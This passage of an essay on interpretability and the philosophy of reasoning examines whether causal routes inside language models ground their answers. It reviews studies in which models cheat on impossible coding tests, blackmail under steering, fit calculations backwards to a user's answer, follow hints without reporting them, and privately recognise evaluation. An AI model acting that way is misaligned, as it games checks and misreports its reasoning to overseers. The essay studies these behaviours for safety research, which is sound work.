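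The other test sets programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution can meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and used this to write a shortcut that passed the tests but did not work in general. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering it towards "calm" made it cheat less often.

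The written reasoning was an unreliable sign of what was happening inside the model. When the researchers weakened the "calm" representation, the model cheated more and its text contained outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the strengthened representation.

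These experiments show that representations of emotion can change how often the model blackmails someone or cheats, which are actions rather than beliefs. Steering could change whether the model cheats without changing its belief, because its text may correctly state that no honest solution will pass the tests whether or not it goes on to cheat. Actions can have deviant causes too, as the climber's case shows, but there the route leads from a want and a belief to an action. Of these experiments, only the one with the Tylenol dose starts from something like evidence, and it doesn't extend to the model's answer.

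Steering also shows what a state can do, which may not be what it ordinarily does. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage. So we can't infer a vector's effect at its ordinary level from its effect at a much higher one. The rate of 0 per cent comes closer to showing that desperation is necessary, but pushing a state in the opposite direction can remove more than was there to begin with.

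The vector's natural rise before cheating and the effect of steering support each other, and desperation may well contribute to cheating in ordinary runs. To test this, one could replace the "desperate" component during an impossible task with its value from a similar task that has an honest solution. If the model then cheated less often, desperation at its ordinary strength would have contributed to the cheating.

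### Emotion, or a representation of one?

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the vectors should be called emotions, even functional ones. They argue that an emotion involves both interpreting a situation in light of a person's concerns and reorganising how the person thinks, for instance by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. The researchers found some evidence of interpretation, since the vectors respond to context. But each emotion also had a consistent vector, whereas studies of the human brain have found that instances of the same emotion vary a great deal. Goldenberg and Gross think this suggests that the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words. As for reorganising thought, they argue that a network's computation has the same structure on every pass, so a representation of fear influences the output just as any other feature of the context does.

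Their argument about the second job rests on the network's architecture, not on measurements. The architecture is fixed, but the network uses its internal states to compute how much attention to pay to each position, so adding a fear vector could change which parts of the input affect the answer. An experiment could test whether adding the vector narrows attention as fear does in people.

The dispute matters here because the label "fear" suggests a comparison with the juror's panic. If the vector represents that the situation is frightening, it may be part of an assessment of the evidence. If it instead changes how the model processes everything else, the comparison is closer. The steering results are compatible with both possibilities.

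Steering with emotion vectors also works in far smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports changes in behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Some of the changes had little to do with emotion, though. Multilingual Qwen models began to produce Chinese, and Google's Gemma produced emoji. Side effects like these suggest that steering may put a model in a state it would not otherwise reach.

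### A calculation worked out backwards

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. One of its introductory examples shows an intermediate step that affects the answer. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. The researchers found several parallel routes for almost every prompt they studied.

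They then compared three cases in which the model writes out a calculation.

| Task | What the model writes | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find √0.64 | The correct value | Features that compute the square root of 64 |
| Find cos(23423) | A value, supposedly from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Find cos(23423) and multiply by 5, when the user says that the final answer is 4 | A cosine of 0.8 | Features that divide 4 by 5 |

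The model cannot directly compute the cosine of such a large number, and it had no calculator. In the second case it seems to have guessed. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They can't rule out that the model did some calculation their method missed. For example, it might have favoured certain digits because some cosine values are more common than others.

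In the third case, the user claims to have worked out by hand that the answer is 4. The model's next step is to multiply the cosine by 5, so it writes 0.8 for the cosine because that gives 4. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. But this intervention sets features to a negative multiple of their usual value, so it could work through a hidden pathway. A second test avoids this problem because it changes only the prompt. When the researchers varied the answer that the user suggested, the model's steps in the cosine task always led to the new suggestion. In the square-root task, the model kept computing that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some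 second-guessing.

Together, the two tests are good evidence that in this example the written cosine came from the user's answer. The figure therefore doesn't independently support that answer, although it appears to. The tests don't show that the model was wrong to rely on the user, since someone who can't compute a cosine might reasonably trust a person who says they have computed it. The tests also don't explain why the model used the suggestion. Attention brought the suggested answer into the computation, but the method doesn't trace what caused the attention pattern.

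The study used only one prompt of each kind in one model, apart from variations in the suggested answer. The researchers say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They also chose these three prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. Backward reasoning would be much harder to detect in a long argument where nobody suspects it. The study shows that such a route can occur and that researchers can sometimes see it, but it doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

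### Tracing longer reasoning

Later work applies the method to more text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. Shen and colleagues use graphs to decide whether a whole piece of written reasoning matches the computation behind it. Their program traces a small graph for each sentence, condenses it into a list of numbers, and links these lists into a network that represents how the sentences depend on one another. It builds a second such network from the model's average internal state while producing each sentence. The more the two networks differ, the more likely the program is to classify the reasoning as *unfaithful*, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

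This method outperformed earlier detectors on four sets of examples. However, the labels in those examples are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, and nobody checked them against the model's true route. The score also shows only that the two networks differ. It would not distinguish working backwards from guessing or following a shortcut, as Lindsey and colleagues' graphs did.

### Following a hint

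Researchers can study a larger sample if they count how often a hint changes a model's answer instead of tracing each route. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this in *Catching rationalization in the act* with three openly available models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using multiple-choice questions on algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with a hint towards each option in turn, writing out its reasoning each time.

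The hints took one of three forms. In the first, the prompt said that an expert had indicated an answer. In the second, the conversation already contained an answer, supposedly from the model itself, and the user asked for an explanation. In the third, a formatting tag in the prompt marked one option as the correct choice. Comparing the two answers gives three categories:

| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
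|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A different option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | A different option | The same different option |

Hardly any responses fell outside these categories, which suggests that the hints did not merely unsettle the models. If they had, many answers would have moved to options that nobody had suggested.

The model's supposed earlier answer produced the most motivated responses, and the formatting tag produced the fewest. Hints had much more effect on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, where the models often kept their original answer. Gemma, the smallest model, was the most easily influenced.

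The category "motivated" means that the hint made a difference, so in the terms used for the jurors, it was not idle. "Aligned" means that the model gives the same answer without the hint. This category is harder to interpret, because the hint, when present, could still have helped to produce the answer through preemption or overdetermination. So the categories describe how the answer depends on the hint, but don't identify the basis of the answer.

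### Before and after the written reasoning

The most interesting cases are those in which the model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. To separate motivated from aligned cases, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained *probes*, small programs that learn from labelled examples to predict something from a network's internal states. They excluded responses that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", except when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer.

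The probes were compared with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the tested model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes on the internal states at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Probes on the states before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the whole text.

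Before the model starts reasoning, it has given no answer that could show it resisted the hint, so a useful early warning must separate motivated cases from both of the other categories. On this harder task, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, which describes an earlier version of the work that used a single Qwen model, also found that a probe could predict early in the reasoning whether the model would follow the hint.

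These results show that information about whether a hint will change the answer is often present before the model has written anything. The model may first settle on the hinted answer and then write a defence of it, or the probes may be detecting questions on which the model has no strong answer of its own. A hint is likely to succeed on such questions, so a probe could learn to recognise them without detecting any commitment to the hint. The comparison with GPT-5 nano is also somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5 nano received only instructions.

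### The hint disappears and returns

The researchers also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. At the end of the reasoning, the probes for Qwen and Gemma were right more than 86 per cent of the time, and the Llama probes were less accurate. Guessing would be right 20 to 25 per cent of the time, depending on the number of options. The probes stayed accurate even when the model had not followed the hint, so they weren't just detecting the answer the model was about to give. This also means that finding the hint in the model's internal states doesn't show that the hint produced the answer.

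Mirtaheri and Belkin used a probe to track the hint through Qwen's reasoning on general-knowledge questions that included an expert's suggestion. In layer 20, the probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell towards the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

The U-shape doesn't show that the hint bypasses the written steps and has its effect only when the model produces an answer. The hint remains in the prompt throughout, so attention can bring it in at any position. A probe that fails in the middle of the reasoning shows only that this layer doesn't carry the hint there in a form the probe can read. The hint could also have shaped the choice of arguments at the beginning, and its effect would then persist in the text.

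*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) tested that possibility by measuring how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. It found that hints can change an answer through the reasoning even when the text never mentions them. For example, a model whose prompt favours option B might consider B first, look for arguments in its favour and find some. The text would then influence the answer but omit why the model started with B. The paper also found that models mentioned the hint far more often when given more tokens, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings, so some omissions may result from a lack of space.

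### Newer models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models often did not mention the hints that had changed their answers. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, cites their figure for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time. Young argues that such a figure is not an objective property of a model, because it depends on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges the hint.

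Anthropic had meanwhile concluded that its newer models used such hints too rarely for the tests to be informative. In 2026, other researchers repeated the tests on thirty models, including ten versions of Claude, with six kinds of hint. All the models still followed wrong hints some of the time. The newer Claude models did so less than the older ones, but considerably more than Anthropic had reported. A user's opinion now had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the hint with the strongest effect was code that appeared to reveal the grader's answer.

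In this replication, every model was more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of that difference was spurious, because models sometimes correct their own mistakes when asked a question again. Leaving out questions that a model had ever answered correctly without the hint reduced the median difference to 19 points.

Part of the remaining difference may arise because a correct hint can lead the model to an option for which there is a good argument, much as Adede's remark led So-Hyun to look at the dog. The model may then write down the argument and leave out the hint. A wrong hint leads to an option without such an argument, so a model that follows it has less to cite besides the hint.

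The rates remain uncertain. The researchers could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1, which followed wrong hints less often and acknowledged them more often in their tests. Part of the discrepancy seems to come from the choice of judge model, since an older and a newer judge classified the same reasoning differently. For many recent models, developers release only a summary of the written reasoning, which might leave out a hint that the original mentioned.

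### Written reasoning and harder tasks

A hint can act through the written steps only if those steps affect the answer. To test whether they do, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, changed one step to introduce an error, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The error might be a wrong number or a confident assertion that a wrong option was right. If the model ended with a wrong answer, they counted it as having followed the error.

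The table shows how often this happened. The figures in brackets give the model's accuracy on each set of questions before any alteration.

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

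Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the sets that were harder for them. The pattern also holds within the exam questions, which all have the same format. Gemma's rate there ranged from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for global facts. When only numbers were changed, its rate rose from 3.9 per cent on school mathematics to 64.5 per cent on difficult arithmetic. DeepSeek's model, whose training rewarded good reasoning, rarely followed errors and did not show the same steady increase.

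The figures for the hard reasoning tasks are probably too high. Two people checked a sample of the continuations. In a random part of that sample, they found that Gemma had followed the error in 24 per cent of the hard tasks, whereas the automatic labels gave 44 per cent. They found rates of 15 per cent for the exam questions and 0 per cent for school mathematics, so the three kinds of task stayed in the same order. The models are also small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

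When a model follows a planted error, the written step has clearly affected the answer. When it doesn't, we learn less. On school mathematics, Gemma usually reached the right answer despite the error and without commenting on it. The written steps may have had no effect on the answer. But the model can still read the original question, so it might rely on a written step when the step is sound and recalculate when it isn't. In that case the step could have been part of the basis for the original answer, even though corrupting it doesn't change the answer. Jia and Mu accept that their test can't exclude sound reasoning behind text that appears to have no effect.

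For hints, this suggests that the written reasoning is more likely to be part of the route from hint to answer on questions the model finds hard. If so, reading the reasoning is most useful on those questions, but it would still not reveal a hint that influenced the first step and went unmentioned. Jia and Mu altered steps the model had already written and did not test hints, so the connection remains to be checked.

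They also tried to change how the model treats a planted error. Probes of Gemma's internal states predicted whether it would follow the error with up to 86 per cent accuracy. But steering along the direction that predicted this, in more than 11,000 continuations, did not change how the model treated errors. Steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome in only 14 of the 57 cases in which the model had followed the error. A state can therefore predict what a model will do without giving researchers a way to change it. The same may be true of the states that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes read, since nobody has yet altered those states to see whether the model stops following the hint.

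## Deciding whether a traced route is deviant

Once researchers have traced a route from a piece of evidence to a model's answer, someone still has to judge whether the evidence is the basis of the answer. None of the philosophers' tests is beyond dispute, but they fail on different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. A reasonable procedure asks five questions in order:

1. Does the represented evidence cause the answer?
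2. Does the model use this route on ordinary inputs?
3. Does the answer follow when the evidence becomes stronger or weaker, or points the other way?
4. Does the effect vanish when the evidence is discredited?
5. Did training build this link because the evidence bears on the answer?

An early failure makes the later questions pointless. There is no route to judge if the evidence has no effect on the answer, and judging a route that operates only during an experiment does not help explain the model's ordinary answers.

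### Establishing that the route is real

Patching can show whether the represented evidence causes the answer, provided the experimenter both restores and removes the state and checks for backup components. Eftekharizadeh separates four findings that researchers often conflate: that a state contains some information, that a method attributes an effect to certain components, that disturbing those components changes the output, and that the model uses the information. Only the last finding would show that the evidence caused the answer.

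The effect must also come from something the model does without intervention on its internal states. Changing the prompt instead of those states helps, because any state that results from a prompt is one the model can reach by itself. An experimenter can use patching to find a candidate route, then change the prompt in ways that should affect only that route. Lindsey and colleagues did much the same when they varied the answer that a user suggested. If no prompt change does this, she can clamp later neurons to their usual ranges, as Liu and Chen did, but their test misses some pathways that stay within those ranges. Sometimes the right conclusion is that nobody has established the route.

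### Changing the evidence and then discrediting it

*ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with conflicting arguments, distinguishes three ways to attack an argument. *Undermining* attacks a premise, *undercutting* attacks the step from premise to conclusion, and *rebutting* attacks the conclusion. At Mansour's trial, proof that someone forged the fingerprint report would undermine the evidence. Proof that the knife with his prints on it was not the murder weapon would undercut it, and a good alibi would rebut the charge of guilt.

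An alibi doesn't help test a route, because it could change the verdict without changing how the fingerprints affect it. Undermining and undercutting both help, but they test different things. The juror who trusts a coin would drop her verdict if she learned that the coin had really come up tails, but she might keep it if told that coin tosses have nothing to do with guilt, even though the toss is her basis. So a model that ignores an undercutting remark may still be relying on a bad basis in the normal way, whereas one that ignores an undermining remark probably never relied on the content of the evidence.

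A small experiment could test how a route responds when the evidence changes or is discredited. Suppose patching has found two states through which the fingerprint evidence affects a model's verdict on Mansour, one representing how well the evidence supports his guilt and the other representing alarm. The experimenter writes several versions of the trial summary and records how much each raises the score for "guilty" over "innocent", compared with a summary without fingerprint evidence. She then uses path patching to measure how much of the change passes through each state. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that the two contributions add.

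| Fingerprint evidence in the summary | Whole effect | Through support | Through alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smudged partial print that fits Mansour | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A full set of prints that match | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| A full set that matches someone else | −1.1 | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| A full match, but someone forged the report | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A full match, but on a knife unconnected with the murder | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
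| A full match, and a clerk misspelt the judge's name | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Judged by the whole effect alone, the model responds fairly well to the evidence. Its leaning towards "guilty" grows with better evidence, reverses when the prints belong to someone else, and shrinks when the evidence is discredited. The separate columns show that these changes come from the support route. The alarm route adds about one point whatever the prints show, and it keeps 1.0 of its 1.1 points when the knife turns out to be irrelevant. The alarm route resembles the panicking juror, and the support route resembles Miss Knowit.

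Telling the juror that the report was forged is a less revealing way to discredit the evidence, because it also reduces the alarm. Learning that there was never a match would calm most people, including a juror who had convicted out of panic. Telling the juror that the knife is irrelevant is better because it leaves the alarming facts in place and removes only their bearing on the case.

The misspelt name controls for the effect of adding any correction at all. Such controls are necessary because irrelevant text can also change a model's confidence. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions was 0.85 with no evidence, but it fell to 0.71 when Kim and colleagues added evidence that belonged to a different question, which should have left it unchanged.

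The correction's position also matters, because attention normally reads only earlier positions. A correction that comes after the fingerprint sentence cannot alter the internal states at that sentence. The state for "the prints match" will still be there, so the experimenter should look for a change in its effect on the verdict. She should also put the correction first in some versions, and check that the model has understood it, because misunderstanding the point about the knife is a different fault from deviance.

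### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have run this experiment on a traced route, but several have varied the evidence and its credibility and measured the effect on the answers.

Models generally revise their beliefs in the right direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models short reports about a hypothesis, for example that a drug increases the activity of a certain gene. A report that a related drug increased the gene's activity counted as support, and a report that it decreased the activity counted against. On average, every model's belief in the hypothesis rose after supporting reports, fell after refuting ones and changed little after inconclusive ones.

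But a test of this kind can't distinguish evidence from mere suggestion. *Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that someone has mentioned, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models show it as people do. An estimate that rises and falls with an arbitrary number varies perfectly with that number's content. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a model with 120 billion parameters ignored such numbers when it knew the true quantity and almost copied them when the researchers had invented the quantity. The paper adds that copying may be rational, because the number is the only information available about an invented quantity. Telling the model that the number was random would be a way to decide whether it was anchored or using the number as evidence.

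Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, came nearest to discrediting the evidence in this way. They added a line to four-option questions saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain option was correct, and sampled hundreds of answers per question from three small models. One model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had almost as much.

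They compared two of the models with an ideal reasoner. Suppose that a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option X is correct, the source names it with probability r, and if X is wrong, with probability (1 − r)/3. Hearing the source name X should therefore multiply the odds of X by

r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r).

A source that is right half the time should triple the model's odds on X. If the model gave X a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, it should move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. A source that is right a quarter of the time is no better than chance, so the model should not move. If the source is right less often than that, the odds should fall.

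Both models moved substantially towards X even when the prompt said that the source was right 25 per cent of the time, or never. A small shift remained when the source was openly malicious, and warnings not to trust a quoted passage weakened its effect without removing it. The models did move away from X when the hint said that the answer was *not* X, so they could respond to an explicit reversal. Inferring that a source which is never right must be wrong this time takes an extra step, and models with two or three billion parameters may fail to take it. But they don't need that step to see that they should ignore a source that is right 25 per cent of the time, which is chance level, so part of the hint's effect probably doesn't depend on its being evidence.

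Larger models differ from one another. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told four models that a source with a stated track record had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often each model switched to that option after first answering correctly.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
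| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's trust in a source depends on the source's stated record, and Claude's does too, to a lesser degree. Qwen's switching rate hardly changes with the record, as one would expect if merely mentioning an option made it switch. GPT-5.4's rate hardly changes either, but it seldom switches at all. The study did not report how often models switched to the same option when no one had recommended it, so some of these switches may have nothing to do with the source. The models also answered without written reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason first.

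Other designs would suit the experiment on Mansour. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) keeps a source's estimate the same and changes only its record, in which checkers found either 95 or 55 per cent of its earlier reports accurate. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a remark that suggests a belief, then a second remark that cancels the suggestion, strengthens it or leaves it alone. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares replies that only express doubt, such as asking whether the model is sure, with replies that supply new evidence. None of these designs shows which internal route produced the answer, so an experimenter would have to combine them with patching.

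### Why training built the link

To test whether training built a link *because* the evidence bears on the answer, we can ask whether the same training would have built it if the evidence had been worthless. Guo and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort on a very small network in a fully controlled setting. They trained it to respond to hints from an informative source and ignore hints from an uninformative one, then rewarded it for following hints from either. Afterwards, its answers also moved substantially towards the uninformative source's hints, though less than towards the informative source's. The reward would have strengthened the habit of following hints whether or not the hints were informative, so the part of the network's response that came from this reward fails the test.

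In a real model, one can at least find out when the link changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It joined the early layers of a model from one stage of training to the later layers of the same model from another stage. Factual statements, which the model judged alike at both stages, served as a control. If the answer changes when only the later layers are swapped, training has changed how the model uses what it represents. This method could also show whether the link from fingerprints to "guilty" already existed when the model had only learned to predict text, or appeared when raters began to reward its answers.

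This shows when the link formed but not why. Explaining it would require records of what the developers rewarded, or copies of the model trained under different rewards, and outsiders rarely have either. Guo and colleagues turned to a small network because they lacked intermediate versions of the language models they studied. The title *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* points to a further complication. If training a model not to give in to pressure can also make it worse at responding to evidence, the two responses probably share some links, and it may be wrong to look for one purpose behind each.

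### Four routes compared

The table applies the philosophical tests to four routes from earlier sections. To apply them, one has to say what the reason and the result are in each case:

- **Fear:** the reason is the dose the user reports, and the result is a warning. Nobody has shown that the model's fear produces the warning, so the table assumes it.
- **Desperation:** the reason is that every honest attempt has failed, and the result is a decision to cheat.
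- **Fitted steps:** the reason is the user's claim that the final answer is 4, and the result is a cosine of 0.8.
- **Planted pathway:** the reason is the content that an experimenter patches in, and the result is the next word.

| Test | Fear | Desperation | Fitted steps | Planted pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route stays inside the network | basis | basis | basis | basis |
| Direct cause (McCain) | not a basis, if fear is a separate step | not a basis, if desperation is a separate step | basis | basis |
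| Result varies with the reason's content | basis | unclear | basis | depends on the wiring |
| Manifests a habit (Turri) | basis | basis | basis, if the pattern recurs | not a basis |
| Taking causes the reason to have its effect (Ye) | open | probably not a basis | probably a basis | not a basis |
| Reason has its effect by making the result rational (Wedgwood) | basis | not a basis | depends on whether the user is credible | not a basis |
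| Built-in rule (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | not a basis without a connecting thought | not a basis | basis | not a basis |
| Capacity with the function of following reasons (Jewell) | depends on training | not a basis | depends on training | not a basis |

The tests differ most on the planted pathway. It lies inside the network, and its units represent nothing, so they don't appear on McCain's list of causes and the patched content counts as a direct cause. Whether the result varies suitably with the content depends on how the experimenters wired the pathway, because some of Liu and Chen's units push towards the answer that normally goes with their input and others push in a random direction. The remaining tests exclude the route because nothing in the model's own history or habits connects the content with the answer. The procedure also excludes it, at its second question, without needing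 a theory of basing.

The tests disagree about desperation because they treat the reason differently. A model that regularly cheats after repeated failure has a habit, which satisfies Turri's test unless the habit must be one of treating failure as a reason. Adding desperation from outside also made cheating more common, with no new failures to justify it. That looks like the climber's nerves, which is why the table's entry for Ye's test counts against the route. But the model might also treat the failures as a reason to give up on honesty, in which case it cheats for a bad reason in the normal way. To check, one could tell the model after several failures that the time limit was a mistake and that its first solution is fine. If it still cheated, the failures would not be its reason. The cheating is equally bad either way, since finding the basis of an action does not excuse it.

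The fitted steps pass most tests for a non-deviant route. Dividing 4 by 5 is the right way to get the cosine from the user's claim, so the claim is probably the normal basis of the figure. Wedgwood's test also requires that trusting the user be rational, and the result of Jewell's depends on whether the model follows users' claims because they tend to be true or because raters like agreement. The fault is that the text presents the figure as the result of a calculation. That calculation never took place, so no test would count it as the figure's basis.

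### Why fear need not be deviant

A route through an emotion need not be deviant, even though the climber's and the panicking juror's are. An experienced nurse may grow uneasy as a patient's readings worsen, and call a doctor because of her unease. If the unease depends on how bad the readings are and goes away when she learns that the monitor was faulty, it is how she appreciates the evidence, and the readings are still her reason for calling.

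The representation of fear in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose with the dose, which makes it more like the nurse's unease than the juror's horror. But the second half of the route, from fear to advice, could still be faulty, for example if fear of any kind made the model refuse to discuss medicine. One would have to check that the model still gives different advice for different drugs and doses when this representation is active, and that both the fear and the warning subside when the user explains that the 8,000 was a typo for 800.

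The nurse can answer the objections to this route from the tests that exclude it or cast doubt on it. McCain's test excludes the route only if we count the fear as a separate step. We could as reasonably count the fear as the model's assessment that the dose is dangerous. The dose would then affect the advice through an intermediate judgement, as the mud on the carpet affects the detective's suspicion. On this reading, the fear might even be the taking that Ye requires, because it would make the dose count in favour of a warning.

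### Following an expert and not mentioning it

People learn much of what they know from others, and testimony is a good basis for belief. The expert's conclusion in Eftekharizadeh's prompts was false, but the models had no way to detect that. Ravikiran and Vohra found that an expert's choice moved models from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for a majority's choice. They decline to call this irrational. A model with an uncertain answer has good reason to change it when an expert disagrees.

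How much to defer to a source depends on who is deferring. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) examined nine models and found that a source with the same reliability can help a model on questions it answers poorly and harm it on questions it answers well. No rule based only on the source was best for any of the models. So when a hint changes a model's correct answer to a wrong one, that is weak evidence of a bad route.

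A model that follows the expert and then explains its answer without mentioning him has misreported the basis of that answer. This is the fault Wiley describes, and it is serious for anyone who relies on the explanation, but the answer may still be properly based. That depends on whether the model followed the expert *as an expert*. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) warns that experiments with short descriptions of sources measure sensitivity to the description, which need not reflect any learning about who is reliable. The stated track records help answer this question. Gemma's rate of switching suggests that it treats the expert's answer as testimony, while Qwen's suggests that it is drawn to a named option regardless of who names it.

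### If deviance lies in why a route runs

Ye's view raises an objection to this tracing. If deviance depends on why a reason has its effect, and not on the route it takes, a complete map of the steps from the fingerprint sentence to "guilty" would not settle whether the causal chain is deviant.

The objection is correct about a map of a single run. Two networks could pass the same numbers through the same steps on one input, although one of them would have done the same for any sentence containing the word "fingerprints". But Ye's taking is itself a cause, which is present when the reason has its effect. In a network, it would have to be somewhere in the weights or internal states, so an experimenter can look for it by asking what the route depends on. Let Y(e, t) be the score for "guilty", where e is 1 if the summary contains the fingerprint evidence, and t is 1 if the model represents fingerprints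 as good evidence of who held a weapon. If t is a structuring cause, then:

- Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) should be large, because the evidence works when the taking is there;
- Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) should be near zero, because it doesn't work without the taking;
- Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) should be near zero, because thinking well of fingerprints incriminates nobody by itself.

All three conditions hold with invented scores of 2.5 for Y(1, 1), 0.2 for Y(1, 0), and 0 for both Y(0, 1) and Y(0, 0). The third condition distinguishes Ye's theory from the simpler view that the reason and the taking are causes of the same sort.

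This lets experiments address Ye's question, but it doesn't settle it. The woman who dreads being seen to sweat would still pass, so we also need to examine how the taking has its effect. And someone could always object that t is merely a state that makes fingerprints effective, without the model *treating* them as evidence.

A defender of tracing may reply that dispositions can be studied too. Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, says that a reason controls a belief when the person is disposed to give up the belief if she loses the reason and to affirm it as long as the reason remains. Discrediting the evidence and then restoring it tests for this disposition. Schönherr also argues that such a disposition can justify a belief even if the reason never causes it. If he is right, evidence connected to a verdict only through a dormant backup could justify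 the verdict, although it would fail the first question of the procedure. On a causal theory, the evidence would still not be the basis of the verdict. A causal theory therefore calls for experiments on what happened in this run, while Schönherr's calls for experiments on what would have happened in other runs.

Researchers can in principle study a network's training history, but experiments on the trained network may not reveal it. If functions come from history, as many philosophers think, two networks with identical weights could differ in function because developers trained one to follow evidence and the other got its weights by a freak accident. Every experiment would give the same result on both. This case is far-fetched for real models, but a milder version is realistic. A link that formed in training for the wrong reason may behave like a good one on every input that researchers try,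 and only the training records would reveal the difference.

Many people who use language models would not care whether alarm or evidence produces a model's verdicts if the verdicts were right 99 per cent of the time. For many uses, reliability is enough, and testing the model on plenty of varied cases will do more good than tracing. Similarly, if a surgeon read the evidence and installed the fitting belief in the juror, the juror would have an excellent record, and the defendant would have no complaint about the juror's verdicts.

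But a record covers only the cases in it. The alarm route in the invented experiment would do well in any court where horrifying evidence is usually sound, and fail once a prosecutor learned to describe weak evidence vividly. Someone who knows the route can predict such failures. This matters most when a model might behave differently under test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal states into ordinary text. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so. A record from such tests may not predict how the model will behave elsewhere.

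Researchers can so far do only a modest part of this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining networks, which has proved difficult, towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal states into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. The need to trace these routes is growing, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so more of the route from evidence to answer lies inside the network.

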